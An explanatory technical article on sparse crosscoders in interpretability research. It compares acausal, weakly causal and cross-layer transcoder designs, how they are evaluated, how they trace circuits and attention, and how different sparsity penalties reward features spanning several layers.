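# Acausal and causal crosscoders and the sparsity penalties that train them

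## What a crosscoder is and how its quality is measured

A crosscoder is a tool for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior through its internal computations. It approximates the activations of several layers of a language model at once, as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. All the layers share one set of dictionary entries, called features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in a preliminary research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). It extends an older tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which handles one layer at a time.

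### Layers, the residual stream and superposition

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Neither module replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that if $h_{\ell-1}$ enters layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside some rescaling steps,

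$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The running vector is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls these equations to show that the stream after any layer equals the token's initial vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. Whatever one layer adds therefore stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it.

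A single coordinate of these vectors usually does not stand for one concept, and single neurons often respond to several concepts with no obvious connection. Under the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so with more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, and reading off one concept also picks up a little of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this interference. It does little harm as long as few concepts are present on any one token. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with mixed responses can arise without superposition, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there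 is no superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo superposition at a single point in the network. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a standard version. Let $x$ be the activation vector for one token. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with a learned vector $w_i$ for each feature $i$ and adds a bias. An activation function then sets most of the results to zero; the simplest, ReLU, zeroes everything negative. What remains is the feature's activation $f_i$. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's decoder vector $d_i$ and adds up the results:

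$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts all the vectors and biases to minimize, on average over many tokens,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|d_i\|.$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, which discourages having many features active, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Templeton and colleagues applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of up to about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations.

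The L1 penalty shrinks activations even where a feature is clearly present, because larger activations incur a larger penalty. Later designs therefore control the number of active features rather than the size of their activations. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each feature, and sets it to zero otherwise. It is usually paired with a penalty on the number of active features. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values on each token. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, averaging $K$ per token, so more complex tokens can use more features.

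The L1 penalty has to include the decoder norm $\|d_i\|$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without making anything sparser. For example, if a feature has activation 6 and a decoder vector of length 1, halving the activation and doubling the decoder vector leaves the feature's contribution unchanged. The error stays the same, but a penalty on activations alone drops from 6 to 3. Repeating this drives the penalty towards zero with just as many features active. Multiplying each activation by its decoder norm prevents this, since $6 \times 1 = 3 \times 2$. Fixing every decoder vector at length 1 also prevents it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a Google release of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, does this by rescaling the vectors after every training step. Penalizing the number of active features avoids the problem without using the norm, because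 halving a nonzero activation leaves it nonzero.

Each feature in a dictionary that covers several layers has several decoder norms, and the designer has to decide whether to use them and, if so, how to combine them.

### Why describe several layers together

Since the residual stream carries forward whatever a layer writes, separate SAEs at every layer learn the same concepts repeatedly. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example. Concepts 1 and 2 are present by layer $L$. The MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into concept 3, perhaps by a logical "and", and all three are still present at layer $L+4$. Across these five layers, per-layer SAEs need ten features for the first two concepts and three for the third, 13 in total. Most arrows in a causal diagram of these features then connect a feature to its copy in the next layer. An ideal crosscoder would need only three features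 and a few arrows.

The duplication also occurs in practice. McDougall and colleagues tried initializing their multi-layer dictionaries with features pooled from trained single-layer SAEs. The pool contained features from different layers that represented roughly the same concept, so they had to go through the layers in order and remove features that nearly duplicated ones already chosen.

Several layers may also build a concept together. Consecutive layers are nearly parallel branches, because the second MLP can read everything that was in the stream before the first MLP updated it. If computing a concept takes one step and the model has more layers than it needs, one MLP can do part of the computation and the next can do another part, with neither depending on the other. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. A dictionary fitted to either MLP's output alone would capture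 only part of the concept. The residual stream reduces this problem by adding the parts together, which Templeton and colleagues give as one reason for training their SAEs there.

Shi and colleagues rightly distinguish two ways a trained feature can come to have sizable decoder vectors at many layers. Several layers may have built the concept jointly, or one layer may have built it and later ones merely amplified it. The decoder norms alone are not enough to tell which happened. Not every concept spreads across many layers. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a modified crosscoder, distinguishes global features from local ones, which belong to one layer or a narrow band of layers. Its examples of local features include neurons that store particular facts at identifiable depths. A dictionary for many layers has to accommodate both global and local features.

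### The general formula

Write $a^\ell$ for a token's activations at layer $\ell$. Each crosscoder feature has one encoder vector $w_i^\ell$ and one decoder vector $d_i^\ell$ for every layer. Its activation adds up contributions from all the layers, and each layer's reconstruction uses that layer's own decoder vectors:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell w_i^\ell \cdot a^\ell + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^\ell = b^\ell + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^\ell.$$

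The activation $f_i$ has no layer index, so on a given token a feature has the same strength at every layer. The vector it contributes can differ between layers in direction and length. A concept confined to layer 5 can still have a feature, whose decoder vectors at the other layers are close to zero.

The loss in the original note adds the squared errors of all the layers to an L1 penalty with the decoder norms summed:

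$$\sum_\ell \|a^\ell - \hat{a}^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|.$$

Other versions use the norm of the concatenated decoder vectors, or drop the norms and count active features, as Demou and colleagues do with BatchTopK. The choice affects what training rewards. Activations differ in size between layers, and the layers with the largest vectors would dominate the error without a correction, so Lindsey and colleagues normalize each layer separately before training.

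If the sums include only one layer, the formula is that of an SAE. The other variants differ in which layers a feature can read from and write to. In an acausal crosscoder, every feature can read from and write to all the layers, while in a causal crosscoder, each feature reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a transcoder differs from an SAE only in its training objective. An SAE learns to reproduce its own input, while a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input. A transcoder's features therefore approximate a computation, whereas an SAE's features decompose an existing vector. In crosscoder terms, a transcoder reads at one site and writes at another.

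Before crosscoders, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) fitted a single dictionary to the pooled output vectors of all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. Each entry had the same direction at every layer, and each layer's vector had its own coefficients. To follow an entry through the network, the paper averaged its 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer. One entry responded to the word "left" in all its senses at the bottom of the network, but by layer 4 its strongest responses were all to the verb, as in "he left Italy".

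A crosscoder treats a feature as the same across layers if it fires on the same tokens, even if its direction changes, whereas Yun and colleagues identify a feature by its direction, whatever tokens it fires on. A concept that an MLP rotates into a new direction would therefore take two entries in the older scheme but only one crosscoder feature. The "left" entry keeps its direction while the tokens that trigger it change with depth. A single crosscoder feature cannot reproduce that, because its activation is shared by all layers.

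### Measuring a dictionary

The basic measure is the squared error, averaged over tokens and, for a crosscoder, summed or averaged over layers. Its raw value depends on how large a model's activations happen to be. Demou and colleagues report squared errors of 0.03 for SAEs on the model Pythia-410M and 1.58 on Gemma2-2B, and most of that gap is a matter of units. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes the units by dividing by the error of a trivial competitor, which always predicts the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

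$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always predicting the mean. Some papers report explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU. The two sets of SAEs just mentioned have FVUs of about 0.01 and 0.13.

Sparsity is usually given as L0, the average number of features active on a token. This is unambiguous for one SAE, but the right count for a stack of SAEs depends on whether they are being used to describe a single layer or the whole model. A concept that persists through 18 layers activates 18 features in 18 SAEs, one at each layer, and can activate a single feature in a crosscoder. The number of features active at one layer shows how concisely a dictionary describes that layer. For descriptions of the whole model, Lindsey and colleagues compare the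 summed L0 of all the SAEs with the crosscoder's L0.

Dictionary size is the total number of features available, including any that never fire. In the 34-million-feature dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, about 65 percent of the features did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. Training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. It also grows with the number of layers, because a crosscoder feature has vectors at all of them. An acausal crosscoder with $F$ features over $L$ layers takes as much compute to train as $L$ separate SAEs with $F$ features each. On an 18-layer model, the compute used to train a crosscoder with a million features could instead train SAEs with 18 million features in total. A comparison at equal dictionary size can therefore favor a different method than a comparison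 at equal compute.

More active features can always lower the error, because each one adds a vector that can fit what the others left over. With enough of them, a dictionary could reconstruct any activation without isolating anything of interest. Comparing errors is therefore informative only at equal sparsity. McDougall and colleagues hold the dictionary size fixed, train at a range of target L0 values and plot the error against L0. Demou and colleagues give every dictionary 16,384 features and a budget of 64 active features per token. L0 is harder to control under an L1 penalty because it is a result of training, and researchers sometimes fix $\lambda$ and compare the total loss (error plus penalty), which is fair only if the penalty measures the same thing in both dictionaries.

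Even at equal sparsity, reconstruction measures only part of a dictionary's quality. FVU weights each direction by how much it varies, which may have little to do with how much the model uses it. McDougall and colleagues therefore also measure how much the language model's prediction loss rises when reconstructions replace the true activations, and they note that the field has no agreed measure of quality. A dictionary can also reconstruct well with the wrong features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues tested whether dictionaries of 3,200 features could recover 3,200 known random directions from artificial data in a 100-dimensional space. When every direction was active equally often, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match among the learned features. TopK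 dictionaries recovered 99.9 percent of the directions.

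## Which layers a feature may read from and write to

In the general crosscoder, every feature has an encoder vector $w_i^\ell$ and a decoder vector $d_i^\ell$ at every layer. The other variants fix some of these vectors at zero before training. A feature with $w_i^\ell = 0$ does not read from layer $\ell$, and one with $d_i^\ell = 0$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction of that layer. These zeros limit what a dictionary can express, regardless of the training data or the sparsity penalty.

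### Patterns of reading and writing

For a feature assigned to layer 2 of a four-layer model, the designs allow the following reads (R) and writes (W):

| Design | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer SAE | – | R W | – | – |
| Acausal crosscoder | R W | R W | R W | R W |
| Weakly causal crosscoder, general form | R | R W | W | W |
| Weakly causal crosscoder, as trained so far | – | R W | W | W |
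| Cross-layer transcoder (strictly causal) | – | R before the MLP, W after it | W | W |
| Windowed crosscoder, two layers wide | – | R W | R W | – |

Acausal features have no assigned layer, so they can all read from and write to the same layers. In the causal designs, a feature's assigned layer limits where it can write. With four layers, a feature assigned to layer 1 can write to all of them, while one assigned to layer 4 can write only to layer 4. A crosscoder can also read from and write to points within layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a paper on how much of a model's performance a crosscoder can account for, uses an acausal crosscoder that covers 17 points before and after the attention modules and MLPs of a small story-writing model.

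Researchers use "weakly causal" in two ways. In the general form, a feature assigned to layer $i$ can read every layer up to $i$, which is how Barez and colleagues define a causal crosscoder. In the versions that Anthropic and Google have trained, the feature reads only layer $i$. Lindsey and colleagues treat this narrower form as one of several weakly causal architectures, while McDougall and colleagues make it part of the definition. The two forms differ less than they appear to in the table, because the residual stream carries earlier contributions forward to layer $i$. Also reading the earlier layers helps only if the concept was clearer there, or if comparing layers helps separate it from interference.

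In a windowed crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues also call "convolutional", each feature reads and writes within its own block of $K$ consecutive layers. With $K = 1$ this is a set of separate SAEs, and with $K$ equal to the number of layers it is an acausal crosscoder. Demou and colleagues describe the window as a hard constraint on locality. A concept that persists for $K+1$ layers needs two features, even if it is clearly a single concept in the data.

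### The cross-layer transcoder

The strictly causal design has different targets as well as different permissions. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream just before the MLP of layer $\ell$, and $y^\ell$ the output of that MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) by

$$f_i^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(w_i^\ell \cdot x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{m} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \sum_i f_i^\ell\, d_i^{\ell \to m}.$$

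Feature $i$ of layer $\ell$ writes the vector $d_i^{\ell \to m}$ to the output of MLP $m$. For example, the reconstructed output of MLP 3 adds up contributions from the features of layers 1, 2 and 3. Training minimizes the total squared error across all the MLP outputs, plus a sparsity penalty.

At its own layer, a weakly causal feature on the residual stream works like an SAE feature, and a CLT feature works like a transcoder feature. A crosscoder on the residual stream needs a decoder vector at every layer where a concept is present, but a CLT needs one only where an MLP adds to it, because the stream carries the concept to later layers.

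### One concept in each design

Suppose an 18-layer model represents a concept faintly at layer 3 and clearly from layer 6, and the concept is gone from the residual stream after layer 10. Suppose also that the best linear reading of the concept averages 1 at layer 3 but 4 at layer 6 when the concept is present, and 0 at both layers when it is absent. Other concepts add roughly normal interference with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3 then gives a false alarm on about one token in 740 at either layer, but it catches the concept 84 percent of the time at layer 6 and only 2 percent at layer 3. Lowering the threshold at layer 3 to 1 would catch half of the cases, but it would also give false alarms on 16 percent of all tokens.

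Separate SAEs need eight features for this concept, one at each layer from 3 to 10, and the one at layer 3 is nearly useless. An acausal crosscoder needs only one feature, which reads all eight layers. The clear signal from layer 6 onwards therefore determines whether the feature is active, and a short decoder vector at layer 3 reproduces the weak signal there. If the interference at layer 3 persists unchanged to layer 6, the encoder can also remove it by subtracting the layer 3 reading from the layer 6 reading, which leaves a signal of $4 - 1 = 3$.

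In a weakly causal crosscoder, a feature that reads at layer 3 can write to all eight layers, but it is too noisy to be reliable. A feature that reads at layer 6 is reliable but cannot write to layers 3 to 5. The dictionary therefore needs both features, and it still reconstructs layer 3 poorly because no feature that can write there reads a clean signal. The general form has the same problem, because a feature assigned to layer 6 could also read from layers 3 to 5 but still could not write to them.

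How a CLT represents a concept depends on which modules build the concept and which remove it. Suppose MLP 3 writes a weak version, MLPs 4 to 6 strengthen it, and MLP 11 cancels it. One feature reading just before MLP 3 could write to the outputs of MLPs 3 to 6 and, in the opposite direction, to the output of MLP 11. It would need no decoder vectors for layers 7 to 10. But before MLP 3, the residual stream contains only the inputs from which MLP 3 will compute the concept. If one linear reading and a threshold cannot reliably detect their combination, the CLT also needs another feature that reads from a later layer. If an attention module cancels the concept instead of MLP 11, the CLT leaves that step out.

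With four-layer windows, covering layers 3 to 10 would take two features, one for layers 3 to 6 and one for layers 7 to 10. The first feature reads from layer 6, so it can use the clear signal there to reconstruct layers 3 to 5. Within its window, it is as acausal as a feature that covers the whole model.

### What acausality costs

The acausal feature describes layer 3 well because it uses information that the model has not yet computed at layer 3. McDougall and colleagues adopted weak causality to prevent this. One drawback of reading from later layers is that the activation does not show at which layer the concept arose on a particular token. If the encoder adds up readings from layers 3 to 10 with equal weights, an activation of 12 could come from a reading of 1.5 at all eight layers, or from a token on which the model first computed the concept at layer 6, with a reading of 2.4 at each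 of layers 6 to 10. The feature writes the same vectors in both cases, so in the second case it adds the concept to the reconstructions of layers 3 to 5, where it was absent. The decoder norms cannot distinguish the two cases because they are the same for every token.

Acausal features also can't be used to run the model forward. Reconstructing layer 3 requires the feature's activation, which depends on layers 4 to 10, but the model computes those layers from layer 3. An acausal crosscoder can therefore only describe a forward pass that the original model has already completed.

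Weak causality only partly removes this circularity. A feature assigned to layer 6 can be computed as soon as the model reaches layer 6, but something still has to compute layer 6 from layer 5 first. A CLT can replace the MLPs. In what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model, each attention module runs as usual, the CLT reads the resulting stream, and its reconstruction replaces the MLP's output. Errors can build up because later features read a stream that already contains the errors of earlier ones, while in training they read only the original model's activations.

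An acausal crosscoder can still help in studying computation if the computation itself comes from the model's own weights. The method in *Interactions between crosscoder features* applies each layer's true function to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the layer below, and asks how far the result lies from the crosscoder's reconstruction of that layer. If $\varepsilon^{\ell}$ bounds the error at layer $\ell$, and $K^\ell$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, then

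$$\varepsilon^{\ell} = K^\ell\, \varepsilon^{\ell-1} + \big\|F^\ell(\hat{a}^{\ell-1}) - \hat{a}^{\ell}\big\|,$$

where $F^\ell$ is the layer's function. Repeating the step up to the last layer would give a proven bound on the model's loss. With current crosscoders the error terms are too large for the bound to say anything useful about a whole model. The approach is nonetheless a sensible use of an acausal dictionary, as it treats the features as a description to check and leaves the actual computing to the model.

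Whether a dictionary is causal depends on its activation function as well as its encoder and decoder permissions, because the activation function can also connect layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, train CLTs in which the features of all 36 layers of the language model Qwen3-8B-Base compete for 360 active places on each token. Each encoder reads a single layer, but strong candidates at layer 30 can push a feature of layer 3 out of the top 360, so whether the early feature is active depends partly on later layers. If it is active, its strength depends only on layer 3. With JumpReLU, or with TopK applied to each layer separately, whether a feature is active also depends only on its own layer.

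### Tracing an effect back to its source

Causal designs are mainly used to find circuits, the chains of features through which a model produces an output. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, feature $i$ reads at layer 10, and feature $j$ reads at layer 1 and writes to every later layer. Suppose an experiment shows that $i$ is active mainly because of the vector $j$ writes at layer 10. That vector's strength depends only on $j$'s activation, which the encoder computed at layer 1. A researcher can therefore attribute the effect directly to layer 1, without tracing copies of the same concept through SAEs at layers 9, 8, 7 and so on. The resulting circuit can be much shallower than the model.

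This step is not valid for an acausal feature. The feature's activation may depend on layer 10 itself, or on layer 15, so part of the supposed cause could come after its effect.

Ameisen and colleagues turn the step back into a formula for CLTs. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, w_t.$$

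The sum runs over the layers that the source feature $s$ writes to before the target feature $t$ reads. The matrix $J$ accounts for how a vector added at layer $\ell$ reaches the target through the residual stream and the attention modules. If both features are on the same token and attention doesn't contribute, $J$ can be omitted. For example, suppose the source has activation 2 and its decoder vectors at three layers have dot products of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with the target's encoder vector. The effect is $2 \times (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 1.8$, and the three writes form a single edge in the graph. Per-layer transcoders might need a separate feature for each write.

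These edges are linear, so a feature's input, before its threshold, is the sum of everything that flows into it. Ameisen and colleagues make the edges linear by fixing the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. They also add the reconstruction errors back as separate, unexplained nodes, so the corrected replacement model's outputs exactly match the original's on the prompt under study, although the two models may produce those outputs through different mechanisms.

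The same idea works within a single layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder whose features read only the residual stream before an MLP but reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. Some features then appear only in the output, and the dot products between decoder and encoder vectors show which existing features contribute to them. One such feature responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", while each of its input features responded to particular words of that kind in particular contexts.

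Tracing back finds the layer where the dictionary reads a concept, which may not be the layer where the model first computed it. If the only feature for the concept in the example reads at layer 6, the trace stops at layer 6, even on tokens where the concept was faintly present from layer 3. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the shortcut probably differs from the model's own causal route. The layers in between may have read the concept and written it again, and only tests against the model can show how much that matters.

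### Why attention stays unexplained

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out that transcoder features read from and write to a single token position, like the MLPs they imitate, so any influence between positions has to pass through attention. Each head in an attention module gives every available position a weight and copies information from those positions in proportion. Circuit tracing with CLTs reuses the weights from the original run, so the graph can show what information a head moved, but not why the head gave those positions the weights it did.

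For some prompts, the main thing to explain is how the model chooses which earlier position to use. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after another "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". The CLT graph had a strong edge from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output, which showed that the model had used the earlier name but not how it had picked out that word among all the others.

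Explaining the weights requires features for the residual stream itself. Before normalization, a head's score for a pair of tokens is $q^\top W_{QK}\, k$, where $q$ is the stream at the token that looks back, $k$ is the stream at the token it looks at, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head. Kamath and colleagues replace both streams with their dictionary reconstructions. If the features have activations $f_i$ on the first token and $g_j$ on the second, the score becomes

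$$\sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j$$

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term credits one pair of features. In the "Aunt Sally" case, important pairs involved features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed these features from the earlier "Sally" as the relevant heads saw it, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names.

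A CLT is poorly suited to studying attention because its features represent what the MLPs add to the residual stream but not what attention adds. It also makes it hard to tell which heads carried an effect. Information passing between two distant features can go through any one head or straight along the residual stream at each layer, so ten layers with eight heads each allow $9^{10}$ routes, about 3.5 billion. Letting features write to several layers does not solve this. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing SAE features on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention module. They note that the method extends easily to weakly causal crosscoders. However, the edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

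The two causal designs suit different modules, and several projects combine or adapt them. Lindsey and colleagues suggested using strictly causal features for MLP outputs and weakly causal ones for attention outputs. HeadVis, an attention-head analysis tool described in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, takes its features from a weakly causal crosscoder with 10 million features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a different approach, in which the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University adds an interpretable substitute for attention to the MLP transcoders.

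### Counting the weights

The layers a feature may read from and write to also determine how many parameters it has. The figures below are calculated from the definitions, not taken from published measurements. They are for an 18-layer model with $d$-dimensional vectors and exclude biases. The calculation for the causal designs treats features as evenly spread over the layers.

| Design | Encoder weights per feature | Decoder weights per feature | Total |
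|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer SAE | $d$ | $d$ | $2d$ |
| Windowed crosscoder, four layers wide | $4d$ | $4d$ | $8d$ |
| Weakly causal crosscoder, as trained so far | $d$ | $9.5d$ | $10.5d$ |
| Cross-layer transcoder | $d$ | $9.5d$ | $10.5d$ |
| Weakly causal crosscoder, general form | $9.5d$ | $9.5d$ | $19d$ |
| Acausal crosscoder | $18d$ | $18d$ | $36d$ |

The 9.5 is an average, because a feature assigned to layer 1 writes to 18 layers and a feature assigned to layer 18 writes to one. If features are spread evenly across $L$ layers, a feature that reads a single layer has $d(L+3)/2$ weights on average. Dividing Barez and colleagues' formula for the size of a whole CLT by the number of features gives the same result. An uneven spread would change the average, up to $19d$ in the 18-layer case if every feature were assigned to layer 1.

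By these counts, the acausal crosscoder in the earlier example uses the fewest features but the most weights. Its single feature for the concept has $36d$ weights, many of them close to zero. Two weakly causal features assigned to layers 3 and 6 have $17d$ and $14d$ weights, for a total of $31d$. The eight SAE features have $16d$ in total.

The number of weights is an imperfect guide to the amount of computation. The encoder has to evaluate every feature to find out which are active, but the decoder needs only the vectors of the active features. If software skips the inactive ones in the decoder, most of the remaining computation is in the encoder. There, a weakly causal feature that reads one layer needs no more computation than an SAE feature, while an acausal feature needs 18 times as much. McDougall and colleagues use such software and report that it reduces the growth of computation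 with depth from quadratic to roughly linear.

The dictionary takes up the same amount of memory even when inactive features are skipped. A CLT has $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, one for each permitted pair of layers. That makes 171 for 18 layers and 666 for 36, so doubling the depth nearly quadruples the size of the decoder if the number of features per layer stays fixed. The dictionaries that Zhuo and colleagues compare have 32,768 features at each of 36 layers, for a total of about 1.2 million features and 21.8 million decoder vectors.

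This growth limits what laboratories train. McDougall and colleagues built CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Their weakly causal crosscoders cover four layers of each model, which reduces the average feature to $3.5d$ weights but makes it harder to tell at which layer a concept arises. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the four layers are 9, 17, 22 and 29. A concept that arises at layer 10 can have no feature before layer 17, so the dictionary cannot show whether it arose at layer 10 or layer 16.

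## What each sparsity penalty rewards

Even with a fixed architecture, different dictionaries can often reconstruct the same activations equally well. If a concept is present at all 18 layers of a model, an acausal crosscoder can describe it with one feature that writes to every layer, or with 18 features that write to one layer each. The sparsity penalty partly determines which description the crosscoder learns, and the penalties in use treat the two very differently.

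### The formulas

The summed-norm penalty of the original crosscoder is, for one token,

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|.$$

The concatenated-norm penalty joins a feature's decoder vectors for all layers into one long vector $D_i$ and uses its length:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|D_i\|, \qquad \|D_i\| = \sqrt{\sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|^2}.$$

A feature with decoder norms of 3 and 4 at two layers has a summed norm of 7 and a concatenated norm of 5. The two norms are equal only if the feature writes to a single layer. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that an ordinary SAE would use the concatenated norm if its input were all the activations stacked into one vector. They study crosscoders that cover one layer of both a base model and its chat-tuned version, but the algebra is the same with layers in place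 of models.

Ameisen and colleagues train their CLTs with a penalty that bends the concatenated norm:

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, f_i\, \|D_i\|\big).$$

The function tanh rises almost in a straight line from 0 and then levels off at 1, and the constant $c$ sets how soon it levels off. For small values of $c f_i \|D_i\|$, the formula behaves like the concatenated-norm penalty with weight $\lambda c$. For large values, each active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty, whatever its size, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

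Count-based rules ignore size altogether. With $n$ features active on a token, the plain L0 penalty is $\lambda n$. McDougall and colleagues use a quadratic version that steers $n$ towards a target $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda\, \frac{2}{L_0^\star}\, \big(n - L_0^\star\big)^2.$$

Its slope is $4\lambda (n - L_0^\star)/L_0^\star$, so an extra feature raises the penalty more the further $n$ is above the target, and lowers it when $n$ is below the target. The factor in front is meant to make the slope roughly match the plain penalty's when $n$ is twice the target. As printed, it makes the slope $4\lambda$ there, whereas a factor of $1/(2L_0^\star)$ would make it $\lambda$.

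TopK and BatchTopK have no penalty term, only a ranking. For a crosscoder the ranking needs a norm, because a feature's activation alone does not show how much it writes. Minder and colleagues rank features by

$$v_i = f_i \sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|$$

and keep the $nK$ largest scores in a batch of $n$ inputs. After training, a fixed threshold on $v_i$ replaces the ranking, so that a feature's activity no longer depends on what else is in the batch. Zhuo and colleagues rank the features of their CLTs by $f_i \|D_i\|$ instead. With either score, a feature that makes the cut takes up one place.

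### The price of one concept in 18 layers

Suppose the concept contributes a vector of length 1 at each of the 18 layers whenever it is present. The table gives the penalty for describing it on one token, as a multiple of the penalty for a single-layer feature of that strength under the same rule.

| Rule | 18 single-layer features | One merged feature |
|---|---|---|
| Summed norms | 18 | 18 |
| Concatenated norm | 18 | $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$ |
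| tanh with $c = 0.1$ | 18 | 4.02 |
| tanh with $c = 1$ | 18 | 1.31 |
| Count (L0, TopK, BatchTopK) | 18 | 1 |

The effect of an active feature on the quadratic penalty depends on how many others are active. With a target of 50, if the 18 copies bring the count to 67, merging them into one brings it down to 50 and lowers the penalty by $11.56\lambda$. If the count was already 50 with the copies, merging them takes it down to 33 and raises the penalty by the same amount. Training can then activate 17 other features on that token to reduce the error. TopK has the same effect, since merging frees 17 active places for other features.

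The tie in the first row is exact, and it holds for any strengths. Minder and colleagues prove it for two decoder vectors. Let one feature have activation $\alpha$ and decoder vectors $d^1$ and $d^2$. Replace it with two features that both have activation $\alpha$, one carrying only $d^1$ and the other only $d^2$. The reconstruction is the same, and so is the penalty:

$$\alpha\big(\|d^1\| + \|d^2\|\big) = \alpha\|d^1\| + \alpha\|d^2\|.$$

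Lindsey and colleagues give an equivalent description, in which the summed norm approximates the number of pairs consisting of an active feature and a layer it writes to. One feature writing to 18 layers counts as 18 pairs, as do 18 features writing to one layer each.

A sparsity penalty that uses the concatenated norm pushes features to span layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study of how CLTs can misrepresent a model's computation, correctly explains CLTs this way, because CLT training uses that norm. Crosscoders are commonly explained the same way, but the explanation doesn't apply to the original crosscoder, whose summed-norm penalty is no lower for a feature that spans layers than for equivalent separate features in each layer.

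*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, makes the opposite claim, that summing the norms encourages exclusive features, which write to only one of the two models being compared. This is correct relative to the concatenated norm, which gives sharing a lower penalty. But summed norms do not penalize exclusive features less than shared ones if both give the same reconstruction.

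### Why merging still pays under summed norms

Merging 18 copies of a feature into one frees 17 places in the dictionary. Let $g$ be the error a feature removes at one layer minus the penalty it adds there. A single-layer feature gains $g$, while a merged feature gains $18g$ because it removes 18 times as much error and adds 18 times as much penalty. If the dictionary has room for only 18 features and there are at least 18 concepts that span all 18 layers, merged features would gain $18 \times 18g = 324g$ in total, compared with $18g$ for single-layer features. If the dictionary had unlimited room, each concept would gain $18g$ either way, so merging would give no advantage.

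Mishra-Sharma and colleagues make this argument for two models. A shared feature incurs the penalty twice but also brings the benefit twice, so it is the better use of a scarce place in the dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues likewise attribute their crosscoder's efficiency to merging features, which frees places for other concepts. Places are normally scarce in practice. According to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, even Anthropic's largest SAEs come nowhere near capturing everything a model represents.

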